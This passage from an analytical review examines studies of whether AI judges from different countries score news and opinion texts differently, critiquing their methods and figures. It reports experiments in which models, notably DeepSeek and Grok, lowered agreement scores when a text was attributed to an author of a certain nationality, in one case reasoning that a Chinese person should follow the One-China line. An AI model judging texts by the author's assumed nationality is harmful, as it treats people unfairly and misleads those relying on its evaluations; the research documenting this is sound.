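Yavuz and colleagues argue that the gaps are not random noise because scores for related qualities rise and fall together. The Chinese group's scores for US paragraphs, for example, are low on fluency, conciseness and overall quality. But human ratings of these qualities are also correlated. Arapakis and colleagues found that fluency had a correlation of 0.61 with conciseness and 0.66 with overall quality, where 1 would be a perfect match. Probes that learn from such similar labels, using the same embeddings, will tend to err in the same direction, so three low scores may be little more evidence than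 one.

### Palestine without a neutral topic

The Palestine comparison is the sounder of the two because every model scored the same paragraphs, so differences in content cannot explain the gap. The gap could still come from harsher scoring in general or from a response to Palestine in particular, and the study has no neutral topic to help distinguish them.

Even a gap specific to Palestine would not show whom the models favour, because the study measures how they score texts about a country, not how favourably they treat the country itself. Many of the paragraphs may be hostile to Palestinians, since the harmful framing called for that. A judge that marks a hostile paragraph as highly subjective is, if anything, treating Palestinians more fairly than one that takes it for factual reporting. Similarly, a judge biased towards China might be expected to score an attack on American leaders well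 rather than badly.

### The two missing averages

The cross-topic comparison is the diagonal one from the previous section, which combines differences in severity and content and can cancel out mutual bias. Completing the table requires the Western group's average score for the US paragraphs and the Chinese group's average score for the China paragraphs. The paper reports neither, although the study included all the models and paragraphs needed to calculate them.

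The Palestine result suggests that severity could account for much of the cross-topic gap. Those paragraphs are not about China or the United States, but their average gap is −0.029, two-thirds of the −0.043 found across topics. This is only a rough guide, because the Chinese and American governments take different positions on Palestine.

The individual fluency scores below are invented, but they reproduce the two published gaps, −0.046 and −0.085, and show how both could arise without any national bias.

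| Fluency | Palestine paragraphs | US paragraphs | China paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese group | 0.454 | 0.415 | 0.454 |
| Western group | 0.500 | 0.461 | 0.500 |

In this table the Chinese group scores everything 0.046 lower than the Western group. Both groups score the US paragraphs 0.039 lower on fluency than the China ones, so the origin-by-topic interaction is zero. If the Western group had given the US paragraphs 0.500 instead, the published gaps would be the same, but the interaction would be −0.039.

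The paper gives no error bars for any of the gaps. Each topic has well over a thousand paragraphs, so the main uncertainty comes from the small number of developers and from the probes, which might have given different scores if trained on a different few hundred articles.

### Who built the models

The Chinese group has twelve models: seven BGE, three Qwen and two Jina. The Western group has ten: six Snowflake and four IBM Granite. Since every model counts equally, the study mostly compares BGE with Snowflake.

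BGE and Qwen come from Chinese developers. BGE stands for "BAAI General Embeddings", according to *C-Pack* (2023), and BAAI is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The "Chinese" label does not fit Jina AI, a Berlin company. It now also has an office in Sunnyvale, California, and the American-listed company Elastic bought it in October 2025, after the study came out. According to Günther, Milliken and colleagues in *Jina Embeddings* (2023), they built the tested models on Google's T5 and filtered non-English text out of the training data.

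The Jina models probably did not create the Palestine gap by themselves. They are two of the twelve models in the Chinese group, so if the other ten matched the Western average, the Jina models would have to average 0.17 below it to produce the gap of −0.029. But including them in the Chinese group makes any effect of Chinese origin harder to detect or rule out.

The Western group has the opposite problem. *Arctic-Embed 2.0* (Yu, Merrick and colleagues, 2024) describes how Snowflake built the large v2.0 model, one of the six Snowflake models in the study. Snowflake's researchers started from a version of BGE-M3 that BAAI had not yet trained to produce finished embeddings, then trained it further on their own data. BGE-M3 itself is in the Chinese group, so the study puts two models that share a Chinese starting point in opposing groups. The Snowflake model also has the top score for subjectivity,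 which Yavuz and colleagues counted as a Western strength.

BAAI in turn built BGE-M3 partly with American models. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *M3-Embedding*, started from XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model from Facebook, and used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write some of the training questions.

The other five Snowflake models have no known Chinese ancestor. *Arctic-Embed* (Merrick, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that four of them started from models in the MiniLM and E5 families, which Microsoft researchers created. IBM trained its Granite models in-house, but *Granite Embedding Models* (2025) describes how one of them learned to imitate the similarity scores of a larger model based on the French model Mistral 7B.

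The two groups also learned from much of the same text. Developers train embedding models mainly for search, using pairs such as a question and the passage that answers it. The model learns to place the two close together and unrelated passages further apart. BGE-M3, Granite and Snowflake's models all learned from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, two public sets of English questions. Eight of the twelve models in the Chinese group, six from BGE and two from Jina, are for English only. Any effect of national origin would have to appear despite the large amount of English training text the groups share.

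Newer models can have a developer from one country and a lineage from another. Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* is built on a small Qwen model and trained to imitate a larger one, so a Berlin company with an American owner now offers a model of Chinese lineage. The study did not include this model, but a replication that kept the label "Chinese" for Jina would misidentify the company, even though the label partly fits the model.

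### Size and scale

The two groups differ in size as well as origin. The Chinese group includes Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, while every Western model has well under 1 billion. Embeddings in the Chinese group average about 1,195 numbers per text, compared with 666 in the Western group. The largest Qwen embedding has 4,096 numbers, so fitting a probe to it meant estimating 4,096 weights from only 658 articles.

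The paper's table of model sizes contains errors that would mislead anyone using it to separate the effect of model size from that of the developer's country. It lists one Jina model at 0.4 billion parameters, but the model card for Jina AI's *jina-embedding-b-en-v1* gives 110 million. It lists Snowflake's original large model at 1.5 billion, but Merrick and colleagues give 334 million. These errors do not affect the scores.

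How much text each model processes may also matter. Granite models process only the first 512 tokens, or roughly 400 English words, whereas BGE-M3 can process 8,192. With the default settings that Yavuz and colleagues used, some probes would have learned from whole articles and others only from the opening.

Embedding models also differ in how widely they spread their embeddings. The study's probes use a form of logistic regression that penalises large weights. If a model packs its texts close together, a probe needs large weights to tell them apart, but the penalty keeps the weights small, so the scores stay near the middle of the scale. A model that spreads its texts out will give more extreme scores, even if both models rank the texts identically.

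Suppose two probes both place the Palestine paragraphs on the subjective side, but one gives a typical paragraph a sum of 0.5 and the other gives it 1.0. The formula converts these sums to 0.62 and 0.73. The gap of −0.109 is the same as the subjectivity gap in the study, and in this example it comes only from the spread of the embeddings. Training choices influence that spread, including a setting called temperature, which was 0.05 for the Jina models that Günther and colleagues trained and 0.02 for the Snowflake model that Yu and colleagues built on BAAI's.

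A neutral topic would not fully correct for such a difference, because the gap grows as scores move away from the middle. Two groups of models could give similar scores to bland flood reports and still differ on angry political paragraphs, even if neither group was responding to any country.

### What would settle the question

Yavuz and colleagues acknowledge several limits: the results depend on the quality of the probes, the texts are mostly English, the human labels are not fully reliable, and synthetic texts do not fully represent real-world harms. They also write that they "do not claim causal mechanisms", but they make a causal claim in the results, where they conclude that a model family's origin "systematically influences" its quality scores. In the abstract, they call the differences non-random, although they report no significance test.

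The results also concern only probes, not prompted judges, and Qwen's embedding models are separate products from its chat models. The embedding models could lack any bias that a chat model picks up when its developer trains it to answer questions about politics. Finding no bias with these probes would therefore not show whether a prompted judge from the same company is biased.

Nobody appears to have replicated the study, but the researchers link to public code, and a reanalysis would not need new human ratings. The most important step is to have all 22 models score all the China and US paragraphs, then report the four averages and the resulting difference-in-differences for every label.

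The reanalysis should publish each model's result so readers can regroup them by developer or lineage. It should also retrain the probes on many random resamples of the rated articles, to show how much the gaps vary by chance, and use the human ratings to put every model's scores on a common scale. It could also swap the country names within finished paragraphs, which the original prompts did not do.

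Three of the models could help separate the influence of lineage from that of the developer, which the labels "Chinese" and "Western" don't distinguish. Snowflake's large v2.0 model has the same starting point as BGE-M3, which has a different developer. Snowflake's original large model has a different starting point from both. All three produce embeddings of 1,024 numbers. If the v2.0 model's interaction resembles BGE-M3's, the shared starting point would be the more likely source. If it resembles the older Snowflake model's, Snowflake's later training would be more likely. Three models can't prove either explanation, and the v2.0 model and BGE-M3 are also both multilingual, which could explain a resemblance between them.

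## Models from different countries labelling real news articles

Yavuz and colleagues used probes to score synthetic news. Other researchers have prompted models from different countries to label the same published articles. Because every model gets the same text, any disagreement must come from the models or from how the researchers ran them, but the developers' countries are not necessarily the cause.

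### Two wars in the BBC and the Guardian

For *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 22,066 BBC and Guardian articles from 2020 to 2024 about either Russia and Ukraine or Israel, Hamas and Palestine. Three models labelled each article left, centre or right. DeepSeek-V3 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled each full article several times, and the researchers kept each model's most frequent answer. The third model was a version of BERT, an older kind of Google model that does not follow instructions, already trained to classify political slant. It can process only 512 tokens at once, so the researchers split the articles into overlapping pieces and chose each article's label by a vote across its pieces.

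The table shows the labels for articles published after each war began, in February 2022 and October 2023. (The paper's running text gives some of Gemini's figures for the wrong war; these come from its results tables.)

| Coverage | Judge | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian, Israel–Hamas | DeepSeek | 68.6% | 20.0% | 11.4% |
| | Gemini | 32.9% | 62.2% | 4.9% |
| | BERT | 33.3% | 21.2% | 45.5% |
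| BBC, Israel–Hamas | DeepSeek | 49.0% | 34.5% | 16.5% |
| | Gemini | 11.5% | 83.9% | 4.5% |
| | BERT | 11.6% | 42.2% | 46.2% |
| Guardian, Russia–Ukraine | DeepSeek | 48.7% | 42.9% | 8.4% |
| | Gemini | 9.7% | 87.0% | 3.3% |
| | BERT | 32.0% | 24.0% | 44.0% |
| BBC, Russia–Ukraine | DeepSeek | 33.0% | 53.7% | 13.2% |
| | Gemini | 5.8% | 89.3% | 4.9% |
| | BERT | 16.0% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

For the Guardian's coverage of the war between Israel and Hamas, DeepSeek's most common label was left, Gemini's was centre and BERT's was right.

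The judges also differ on how the coverage changed. With left scored as −1, centre as 0 and right as +1, BERT's average for the Guardian's articles on Israel and Palestine moved right after October 2023, from −0.16 to +0.12. DeepSeek's average moved left, from −0.44 to −0.57, as did Gemini's, from −0.19 to −0.28. A media researcher using only one judge could have reported a shift in either direction, depending on the judge. Some studies do use a single judge. *Beyond the Battlefield* (2025) used the French model Mistral-7B to label how conflict reporting framed events. On a separate set of 32,000 articles with human labels, that model identified 58% of the correct frames, and 39% of the frames it assigned were correct.

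Chandra and colleagues do not report whether DeepSeek and Gemini differ more over one war than the other, but their published shares allow a rough test. In the Guardian's wartime coverage, DeepSeek's average was 0.29 further left than Gemini's on Israel and Hamas and 0.34 further left on Russia and Ukraine. For the BBC, the gaps were 0.26 and 0.19. The gap was therefore about 0.05 larger on Russia and Ukraine for the Guardian, but about 0.07 larger on Israel and Hamas for the BBC. Most of the gap between the two models looks like a general tendency that has little to do with which war an article covers, although the study has no neutral topic that could confirm this.

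### What "left-leaning" means

DeepSeek labelled more articles left than Gemini did, and Chandra and colleagues conclude that it showed a stable left-leaning tendency. This doesn't mean DeepSeek is on the left, because a judge with right-wing standards would also find a lot of left-wing writing in the Guardian. Kennedy and colleagues interpret such results the opposite way, describing Meta's Llama 3.1 as having a left-wing bias because it placed articles further right than the reference labels did. By that logic, DeepSeek would be to the right of Gemini.

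The Guardian may also be left-leaning, in which case DeepSeek's judgments could be more accurate and Gemini's too cautious. The study has no human labels to check this against, as its researchers acknowledge. DeepSeek was the only Chinese judge and Gemini the only other prompted one, so the comparison covers only two products.

The researchers chose not to define left, centre or right in the prompt, so that each model would apply its own understanding of the terms. Some results are hard to interpret. DeepSeek labelled a Guardian photo feature about the border between Finland and Russia as right, while the other two judges labelled it centre. DeepSeek and BERT labelled an article about the Sami people's efforts to save their language in Russia as left, perhaps because of its subject rather than any slant in the writing.

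In October 2023, BERT's weekly average for articles on Israel and Palestine rose from −1.0 to +0.17. Chandra and colleagues suggest that BERT had detected pro-Israel framing, but the task did not require any of the models to label which side an article favoured.

A definition might not have brought the judges much closer together. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four models rate encyclopedia articles about politicians on a five-point scale, from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour. The prompt defined neutrality in eight points, such as avoiding judgemental language. When the researchers repeated the test on 200 articles without the definition, 86% of the ratings stayed the same. The models disagreed widely even with the definition, so each seems to have had its own threshold for calling an article biased.

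### Nine judges and the AllSides labels

Kennedy and colleagues gave nine models a prompt with a few labelled examples and compared the models' answers with reference labels from AllSides. The BBC and Guardian study had no reference labels.

They report both accuracy and Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for lucky guesses. If *p*ₒ is the share of articles on which two raters agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

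κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. In this sample a third of the articles had each label, so chance agreement is one-third no matter how often a judge uses each label. Claude matched 48.0% of the labels, which gives (0.480 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333), or about 0.22. A judge that answered "centre" every time would be right about a third of the articles and have a kappa of 0. (Gemini's accuracy and Grok's kappa in the table below come from applying the same formula to the other figure.)

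| Judge | Developer's country | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 48.0% | 0.221 |
| GPT-5 | United States | 47.5% | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | 47.0% | 0.205 |
| Grok 4 | United States | 42.9% | 0.144 |
| Llama 3.1 | United States | 40.8% | 0.112 |
| Qwen 3 | China | 39.6% | 0.094 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | 37.3% | 0.060 |
| Phi 4 mini | United States | 35.4% | 0.031 |
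| Ministral 3 | France | 33.5% | 0.003 |

The top five models are all American, but the full accuracy ranking does not divide by country. Both Chinese models agreed with AllSides more than Microsoft's Phi did, and the French Ministral did no better than chance. Size seems to matter, since the top four are large commercial models, while the study lists the smaller Llama, Qwen, Phi and Ministral at 8 or 14 billion parameters.

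DeepSeek agreed with the other commercial models much less than they tended to agree with one another. It was the only large Chinese model in the study.

The AllSides labels describe American domestic politics, so how well a model matches them doesn't show whether it is fair about geopolitics. A Chinese model could do badly because it knows less about Republicans and Democrats but still be fair about Taiwan, and an American model could do well but still be unfair about China.

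### The collapse towards the centre

Most of the nine models labelled too many articles as centre, a pattern Kennedy and colleagues call center-collapse. All the commercial models did this, including DeepSeek, but Claude and GPT-5 chose left or right more often than the others, which helped their accuracy. Qwen, Phi and Ministral also favoured the centre, though less strongly. The researchers suggest that safety training makes models overly cautious about politics, but they did not test this.

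DeepSeek's average F1 score over the three labels was only 0.29, well below its accuracy of 37%, a gap typical of a model that rarely uses some of the labels. Yet in the BBC and Guardian study, an earlier version of DeepSeek chose "centre" far less often than Gemini did. The two studies used different articles and prompts, so the difference in DeepSeek's behaviour may not be due to the model alone. A finding about one version of DeepSeek may not hold for the next, let alone for Chinese models in general.

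In Vlahos and colleagues' study of encyclopedia articles, an even newer version, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rated 86.9% of articles as neutral. The French model Mistral Medium 3.5 rated about 83% as neutral, xAI's Grok 4 about 68% and Claude Opus 4.6 only 25%. The Chinese and French models were much closer to each other than the two American models were. All four gave the same rating to only 24% of the articles, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.40. Vlahos and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's high share may reflect its restrictions on what it will discuss. Those restrictions would come from the developer's choices or its country's laws, but they would not explain why Mistral's share was nearly as high.

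Loru and colleagues found a similar spread among American models rating news outlets. Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that rates news sites, gives some outlets a medium credibility rating. GPT-4o mini called 75% of these outlets unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 77%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash split them more evenly.

When a model labels almost every article as centre, its labels can hide a national bias that would show on a finer scale. Gemini labelled 89.0% of the BBC's articles on Russia and Ukraine as centre before the invasion and 89.3% afterwards. The BBC's coverage may have stayed neutral, or Gemini may have missed a change.

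Labels can also exaggerate small differences. In Lai's study, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored the credibility of genuine stories from 0 to 1 and labelled each one real or fake. Its average score was 0.940 for entertainment stories and 0.951 for hard news, but it labelled 17.5% of the entertainment stories fake and only 7.4% of the hard news. A study of national bias should therefore collect scores as well as labels.

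### Whether Chinese judges label alike

The best evidence that models from the same country judge news similarly comes from Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*. They had two Chinese models (Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V3) and two American ones (GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) label news articles as left, centre or right. They compared the kinds of mistakes each model made, such as calling a right-wing article centrist. They measured the difference with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two models make the same mix of mistakes and rises towards 1 as the mixes diverge.

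On 4,232 articles about elections, V was 0.058 for the two Chinese models and 0.215 for the two American ones. It ranged from 0.265 to 0.430 for the four Chinese-American pairs. The Chinese models' mistakes were also statistically indistinguishable on race, immigration and abortion, even though Qwen2.5-7B is far smaller than DeepSeek-V3.

Still, four models are too few to establish a national pattern. In two of the six possible pairs, both models come from the same country, so the most similar pair would be a same-country pair a third of the time by chance. The two American models also differed from each other almost as much as GPT differed from the Chinese models.

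Other results from the study matched the developers' countries less closely. On LGBT issues, DeepSeek's mistakes were about as close to GPT's (0.148) as to Qwen's (0.150). Zhang and colleagues also measured whether a model's mistakes placed articles too far right or too far left, on a scale where 0 means an even balance. On elections, all four models erred to the right, by 0.15 for Gemini, 0.20 for DeepSeek, 0.23 for Qwen and 0.48 for GPT. Gemini's score was therefore closer to the Chinese models' scores than to GPT's, which was the outlier.

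The similarity did not clearly reappear in newer versions. Kennedy and colleagues found that Qwen 3 agreed less with each of the commercial models, including DeepSeek V3.2, than most of those models agreed with one another. The articles in both studies were also mainly about American politics, where China has less at stake than it does over Taiwan or the South China Sea.

Models with the same tendency can still disagree about individual articles. In Lai's study, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 both tended to flag genuine entertainment news, wrongly flagging 249 and 297 stories respectively. Only 135 stories were flagged by both models, a third of all those flagged by either. The overall shares in the BBC and Guardian study could hide similar disagreements, or exaggerate how much two models differ.

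### Human labels for coverage of Israel and Palestine

A scale designed for a particular conflict avoids the problems of a left-right scale. Banik, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives*, used about 15,000 headlines and Facebook posts about Israel and Palestine from October 2023 to January 2024. The originals were in English, Arabic, French, Hebrew and Hindi, but the researchers worked with English versions, some of them machine-translated. Three researchers chose among seven labels, including "unbiased", "biased against Palestine" and "biased against Israel". Their agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.65 and 0.68 before they discussed their differences and settled on final labels.

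The researchers then compared several models' answers with these labels on 2,961 texts. GPT-5, with no definitions or examples, matched 55.3% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.34. When unsure, it tended to answer "unbiased", much as other models tend to choose the centre. RoBERTa, an older model from Facebook, matched 12.8% without definitions, 41.9% with them and only 6.2% when the researchers added examples. Because changing the instructions can change one model's accuracy this much, comparing judges from different countries on a single prompt is risky.

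In a smaller sample, GPT-5 matched 68% of the human labels, but its kappa was just 0.09. Accuracy alone is misleading here because most of the texts were unbiased or unclear, so a judge could match many labels without detecting any bias. GPT-5's accuracy fell to 63% when it was given definitions and to 58% when it was also given examples, though the three tests covered different numbers of texts. These results contradict the paper's claim elsewhere that definitions improved GPT's agreement with people.

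Banik and colleagues also examined the mistakes of a RoBERTa model they had trained on the human labels. It often treated a quoted politician's views as the writer's own and took words such as "terrorist" or "occupation" as signs of bias in any context. It classified the headline "Gaza, a ground offensive doomed to failure?" as biased against Israel, although the human annotators did not. Errors like these could be mistaken for national bias in a comparison of judges, especially if one country's newspapers quote officials more than another's.

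*SWARM* (2026) found a related problem in language models that judge Russian propaganda. Trained coders marked whether each of 2,183 search results in nine languages supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. The best model had an F1 score of 0.73. Smaller models too often counted a text as supporting a narrative when it only discussed the same topic. A model that makes this mistake would be unfair to any newspaper that reports Russian claims to refute them, whatever country the model's developer is from.

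All the models in Banik and colleagues' comparison came from American companies, so it cannot test the effect of national origin. *BIPOLAR* (2025) used single statements rather than articles, and found that a French model and several American ones scored statements about Ukraine more positively than statements about Russia. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of news articles using models from Russia, India or the Gulf states, or one on coverage of Taiwan or Kashmir.

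The labelled headlines about Israel and Palestine would make such a test fairly easy. Given definitions but no training on the human labels, RoBERTa missed more than half of the texts that people had marked as biased against Palestine and 42% of those marked as biased against Israel. The bias against Palestine may have been harder to spot in these texts, so the gap doesn't prove that RoBERTa favours Israel. If Chinese, Russian and Gulf models labelled the same headlines, that difficulty would affect all of them, and researchers could see whether the gap between the two error rates changed with the model's country.

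## Experiments that change only the named author, country or endorser

When models score a real newspaper article differently, we can't tell from the scores what in the article caused the disagreement. Name-swap experiments narrow down the cause by changing only the author's nationality, the government that backs a policy, or the country whose view of history a passage gives. Most of these experiments use short statements rather than news, so they are better evidence that names affect a model's judgments than of how much a name would change an article's score.

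### The same statement from "a person from China"

Germani and Spitale (2025), two researchers at the University of Zurich, ran the largest experiment. For *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, they first had four models write the texts: OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 2, the French Mistral Large and DeepSeek Reasoner, a version of DeepSeek that reasons in writing before it answers. Each model wrote 50 paragraphs on each of 24 topics, giving its own position on matters such as vaccine mandates, renewable energy and Taiwan's sovereignty. Science Advances published the study in November 2025 as *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*.

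All four models then rated their agreement with all 4,800 paragraphs from 0 to 1 and briefly explained each rating. Each model rated every paragraph ten times, with different information about its author each time. In the blind condition, the prompt named no author. In the other nine conditions, it attributed the paragraph to "a person", to a person from China, France or the United States, to an unspecified language model, or to one of the four models by name and country. This produced 192,000 ratings.

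In the blind condition, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of a rating model with a writing model. Germani and Spitale take this as evidence that it is premature to talk of models having rival national ideologies. However, they had asked the writing models for "the right position to hold", which encourages moderate answers that most models can accept. High agreement about such paragraphs is weak evidence of how the models would rate a partisan newspaper.

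Taiwan was the exception. DeepSeek's agreement with paragraphs on Taiwan averaged 92% for its own, 87% for Mistral's, 83% for o3-mini's and 56% for Grok's. The prompt named no author, so DeepSeek was responding to what Grok had written, which included calls to recognise Taiwan as an independent state.

Attributing the paragraphs to "a person from China" lowered average agreement in all four models. DeepSeek's fell most, by 6.18 points out of 100 compared with the blind condition. Attributing them simply to "a person" made little difference, so most of the drop must come from the nationality. The effect was much larger across the three international politics topics (Taiwan, the war in Ukraine and the war in Gaza).

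| Judge | Developer's country | Change in agreement on international politics |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | China | −24.43 |
| Grok 2 | United States | −14.22 |
| Mistral Large | France | −4.51 (not significant) |
| o3-mini | United States | −2.64 |

Ukraine, Gaza and Taiwan account for about half of DeepSeek's overall drop in agreement, although they make up only an eighth of the topics. DeepSeek's agreement fell by 23.19 points on Ukraine and rose by 1.17 on Gaza. Since each topic had the same number of paragraphs, its agreement on Taiwan must have fallen by about 51 points.

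The small reversal on Gaza appeared in both the Chinese-built DeepSeek and the French-built Mistral. When the author was American instead of Chinese, DeepSeek's agreement was 2.64 points lower and Mistral's was 2.68 points lower.

On Taiwan and Ukraine, DeepSeek judged Chinese authors much more harshly than the other models did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if models simply favored their developer's country.

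### The reason DeepSeek gave

One of Grok's paragraphs argued for recognising Taiwan on the basis of democracy and self-determination. DeepSeek gave it 85% when the prompt attributed it to "a person" and 0% when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". The 85% came with the criticism that the paragraph overlooked the complexities of the One-China policy. DeepSeek's explanation for the 0% was that a Chinese person would be expected to follow the One-China principle, which holds that Taiwan is part of China, and so should not support independence.

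DeepSeek's agreement with a strongly pro-Ukrainian paragraph, which it had written itself, fell from 95% to 15% when the named author was Chinese. Its stated reason was that the text condemned Russia while China is officially neutral. Its agreement with a defence of press freedom fell from 95% to 20% after the same change, and the stated reason was that China's government controls the media. Naming an American author had a similar effect on Grok 2. Its agreement with a case for universal public healthcare was 95% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from the USA". Its stated reason was that the case did not match the American system.

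Germani and Spitale call the overall pattern an anti-Chinese bias, but these explanations suggest a narrower one, since the models marked down imagined Chinese people who disagreed with their government. Germani and Spitale doubt that the models are xenophobic. They suggest that the models assume people share their government's views and then judge the text from that government's perspective. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, which announced the study, reports a strong anti-Chinese bias but also says that DeepSeek marked down texts on Taiwan because it expected a Chinese person to hold a different view.

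A general bias against Chinese authors should lower the score of a text that defends Beijing's position when it is attributed to a Chinese author, whereas a penalty for a mismatch between author and position should leave the score unchanged or raise it. The study did not test this by pairing texts that take opposing positions. Its results by topic mostly fit the mismatch explanation. DeepSeek penalised Chinese authors on government influence over the media, but not on health misinformation or the regulation of social media, and no model visibly penalised them on the environment. But the models also penalised Chinese authors on pandemic policies and public health, where it is less obvious which position the models would associate with a Chinese author.

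Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, also explains the Taiwan case as a mismatch between author and position, and summarises a preregistered experiment that presented the same texts under different source names. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol rated the strength of a national-security argument about AI policy at 0.36 when it was attributed to the anti-war group CODEPINK and 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans. It rated a civil-rights argument at 0.74 for CODEPINK and 0.72 for College Republicans. A general bias against CODEPINK would have lowered both of the group's scores. Mismatch cannot explain every result, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 also responded differently to two German political organisations on the same side of a debate, and GPT-4o showed no sizeable effect of this kind. All the sources were American, German or Swiss, so the experiment supports the mismatch explanation for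 Chinese authors only by analogy.

The developer's country could still affect how DeepSeek reacts to the word "China". In one comparison, DeepSeek gave a pro-independence paragraph by Grok 50% in the blind condition. It gave 0% when the prompt named the author as "Deepseek Reasoner, a LLM from China", because the text contradicted the One-China policy. In its written reasoning, DeepSeek weighed the quality of the argument against keeping to the Chinese government's view. Germani and Spitale suggest that training may reward models for repeating official positions on sensitive subjects. If so, a Chinese-built judge might apply the government's position whenever a prompt mentions China, which would harm Chinese dissidents more than foreign newspapers. But written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what produced a score, and Grok's drop of 14 points shows that an American model can behave similarly.

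### Identical policies with different backers

Chupilkin's experiment varied which government was named as supporting a policy. One policy would create a shared digital customs platform to simplify export paperwork for small businesses, and the other would create a shared platform for reporting cyberattacks. A final sentence said that the United States, the European Union, China or Russia supported the policy. Four models rated their support from 0 to 100, either with a number alone or with a justification of up to 100 words. The table averages the scores for the two policies, and its last column subtracts each model's score for Chinese backing from its score for American backing.

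| Judge | Answer | US | EU | China | Russia | US minus China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Number only | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 | 13.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Number only | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 | 17.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Number only | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 | 35.1 |
| DeepSeek Chat | Number only | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | With justification | 82.2 | 82.5 | 70.2 | 65.7 | 12.0 |
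| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | With justification | 72.0 | 72.0 | 53.9 | 49.4 | 18.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | With justification | 85.0 | 81.2 | 69.2 | 52.2 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek Chat | With justification | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 | 13.3 |

When the models gave only a number, the three American ones scored Chinese-backed policies 22.2 points lower on average than American-backed ones. DeepSeek's gap was 0.4 points, so the difference-in-differences is about 22 points. This looks like a strong effect of developer origin, although DeepSeek did not favour China over the United States. Its scores were much the same for all four backers, while the American models gave two of them lower scores.

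Asking for a justification, which changes one line of the prompt, nearly removes the large contrast between the American models and DeepSeek. The American models' average gap falls to 15.3 points, mainly because Gemini becomes less harsh, while DeepSeek's rises to 13.3. That leaves a difference-in-differences of only 2 points, with DeepSeek's gap between those of GPT-5 and Gemini. DeepSeek changes even more on Russia, where its gap between American and Russian backing grows from 4.2 points to 27.0, which is larger than GPT-5's or Claude's.

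It is not clear why this line matters so much. The prompt asked for the score first and the justification second. If DeepSeek Chat answered in that order, it chose the score before writing any reasons, so the request for a justification alone changed the score. The effect of this request might also help explain why Germani and Spitale found such large penalties in DeepSeek, since they asked for an explanation with every rating. But the two experiments used different versions of DeepSeek and different tasks, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

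The models' justifications describe the same platform differently depending on its backer. They usually treat American or European support as a sign of credibility and competent administration, but raise concerns about surveillance, data security or dependence when the support is Chinese or Russian. DeepSeek, for example, wrote that Russian backing "may signal ulterior motives".

Chupilkin ran each combination of policy, backer and type of answer only ten times per model, for 640 ratings in all. The repeats show how stable a model's answers are, but two policies are too few to show how it treats policies in general. In the number-only prompt, Chupilkin also described the task as a survey simulation and told the model that it was not expressing a personal opinion, so some of the scores may be guesses about how the public would respond.

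The sample of developers is even smaller, and only one of the four models, DeepSeek, is Chinese. DeepSeek had the smallest gap in the number-only condition, but it would have had a one-in-four chance of doing so even if origin made no difference.

### Rival national accounts of the same event

In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two countries' accounts of a historical event. They collected 109 events involving the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union, such as the First Opium War and the Korean War. Each event has a short neutral description and two accounts. In the American account of the Greek Civil War, the United States helped Greece defend its democracy, while in the Soviet account, Western powers interfered in a popular struggle for independence. A model could choose either account, call both equally correct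 or call both incorrect.

The researchers tested two American models, one Chinese model (Qwen2.5 72B) and one Russian model (GigaChat-Max). They first presented the accounts without labels, then labelled each with its country, and finally swapped the labels. The table gives the results for the 14 events involving the United States and China. Each model judged every event three times, giving 42 answers per model in each condition.

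| Judge | US / Chinese account, no labels | US / Chinese account, correct labels | "Both incorrect", correct labels | "Both incorrect", swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 81.0% / 19.0% | 71.4% / 21.4% | 7.1% | 42.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.6% / 23.8% | 38.1% / 14.3% | 26.2% | 76.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31.0% / 21.4% | 23.8% / 14.3% | 0.0% | 66.7% |
| GigaChat-Max | 71.4% / 14.3% | 14.3% / 23.8% | 0.0% | 14.3% |

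Salnikov and colleagues conclude that the models favour the United States. But the American accounts may also be more accurate or better written, since the researchers drafted some of the texts with language models and then edited them. All four models judged the same accounts, though, and without labels their results don't group by the developer's country. The Chinese Qwen's results resemble those of the American Llama, and the Russian GigaChat's resemble those of the American GPT-4o mini. On events involving the Soviet Union and the United States, GigaChat chose the American account 64% of the time and the Soviet one 28%.

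With correct labels, GPT-4o mini still strongly preferred the American accounts, but GigaChat's preference disappeared. GigaChat judged both accounts equally correct in 61.9% of its answers, up from 14.3%.

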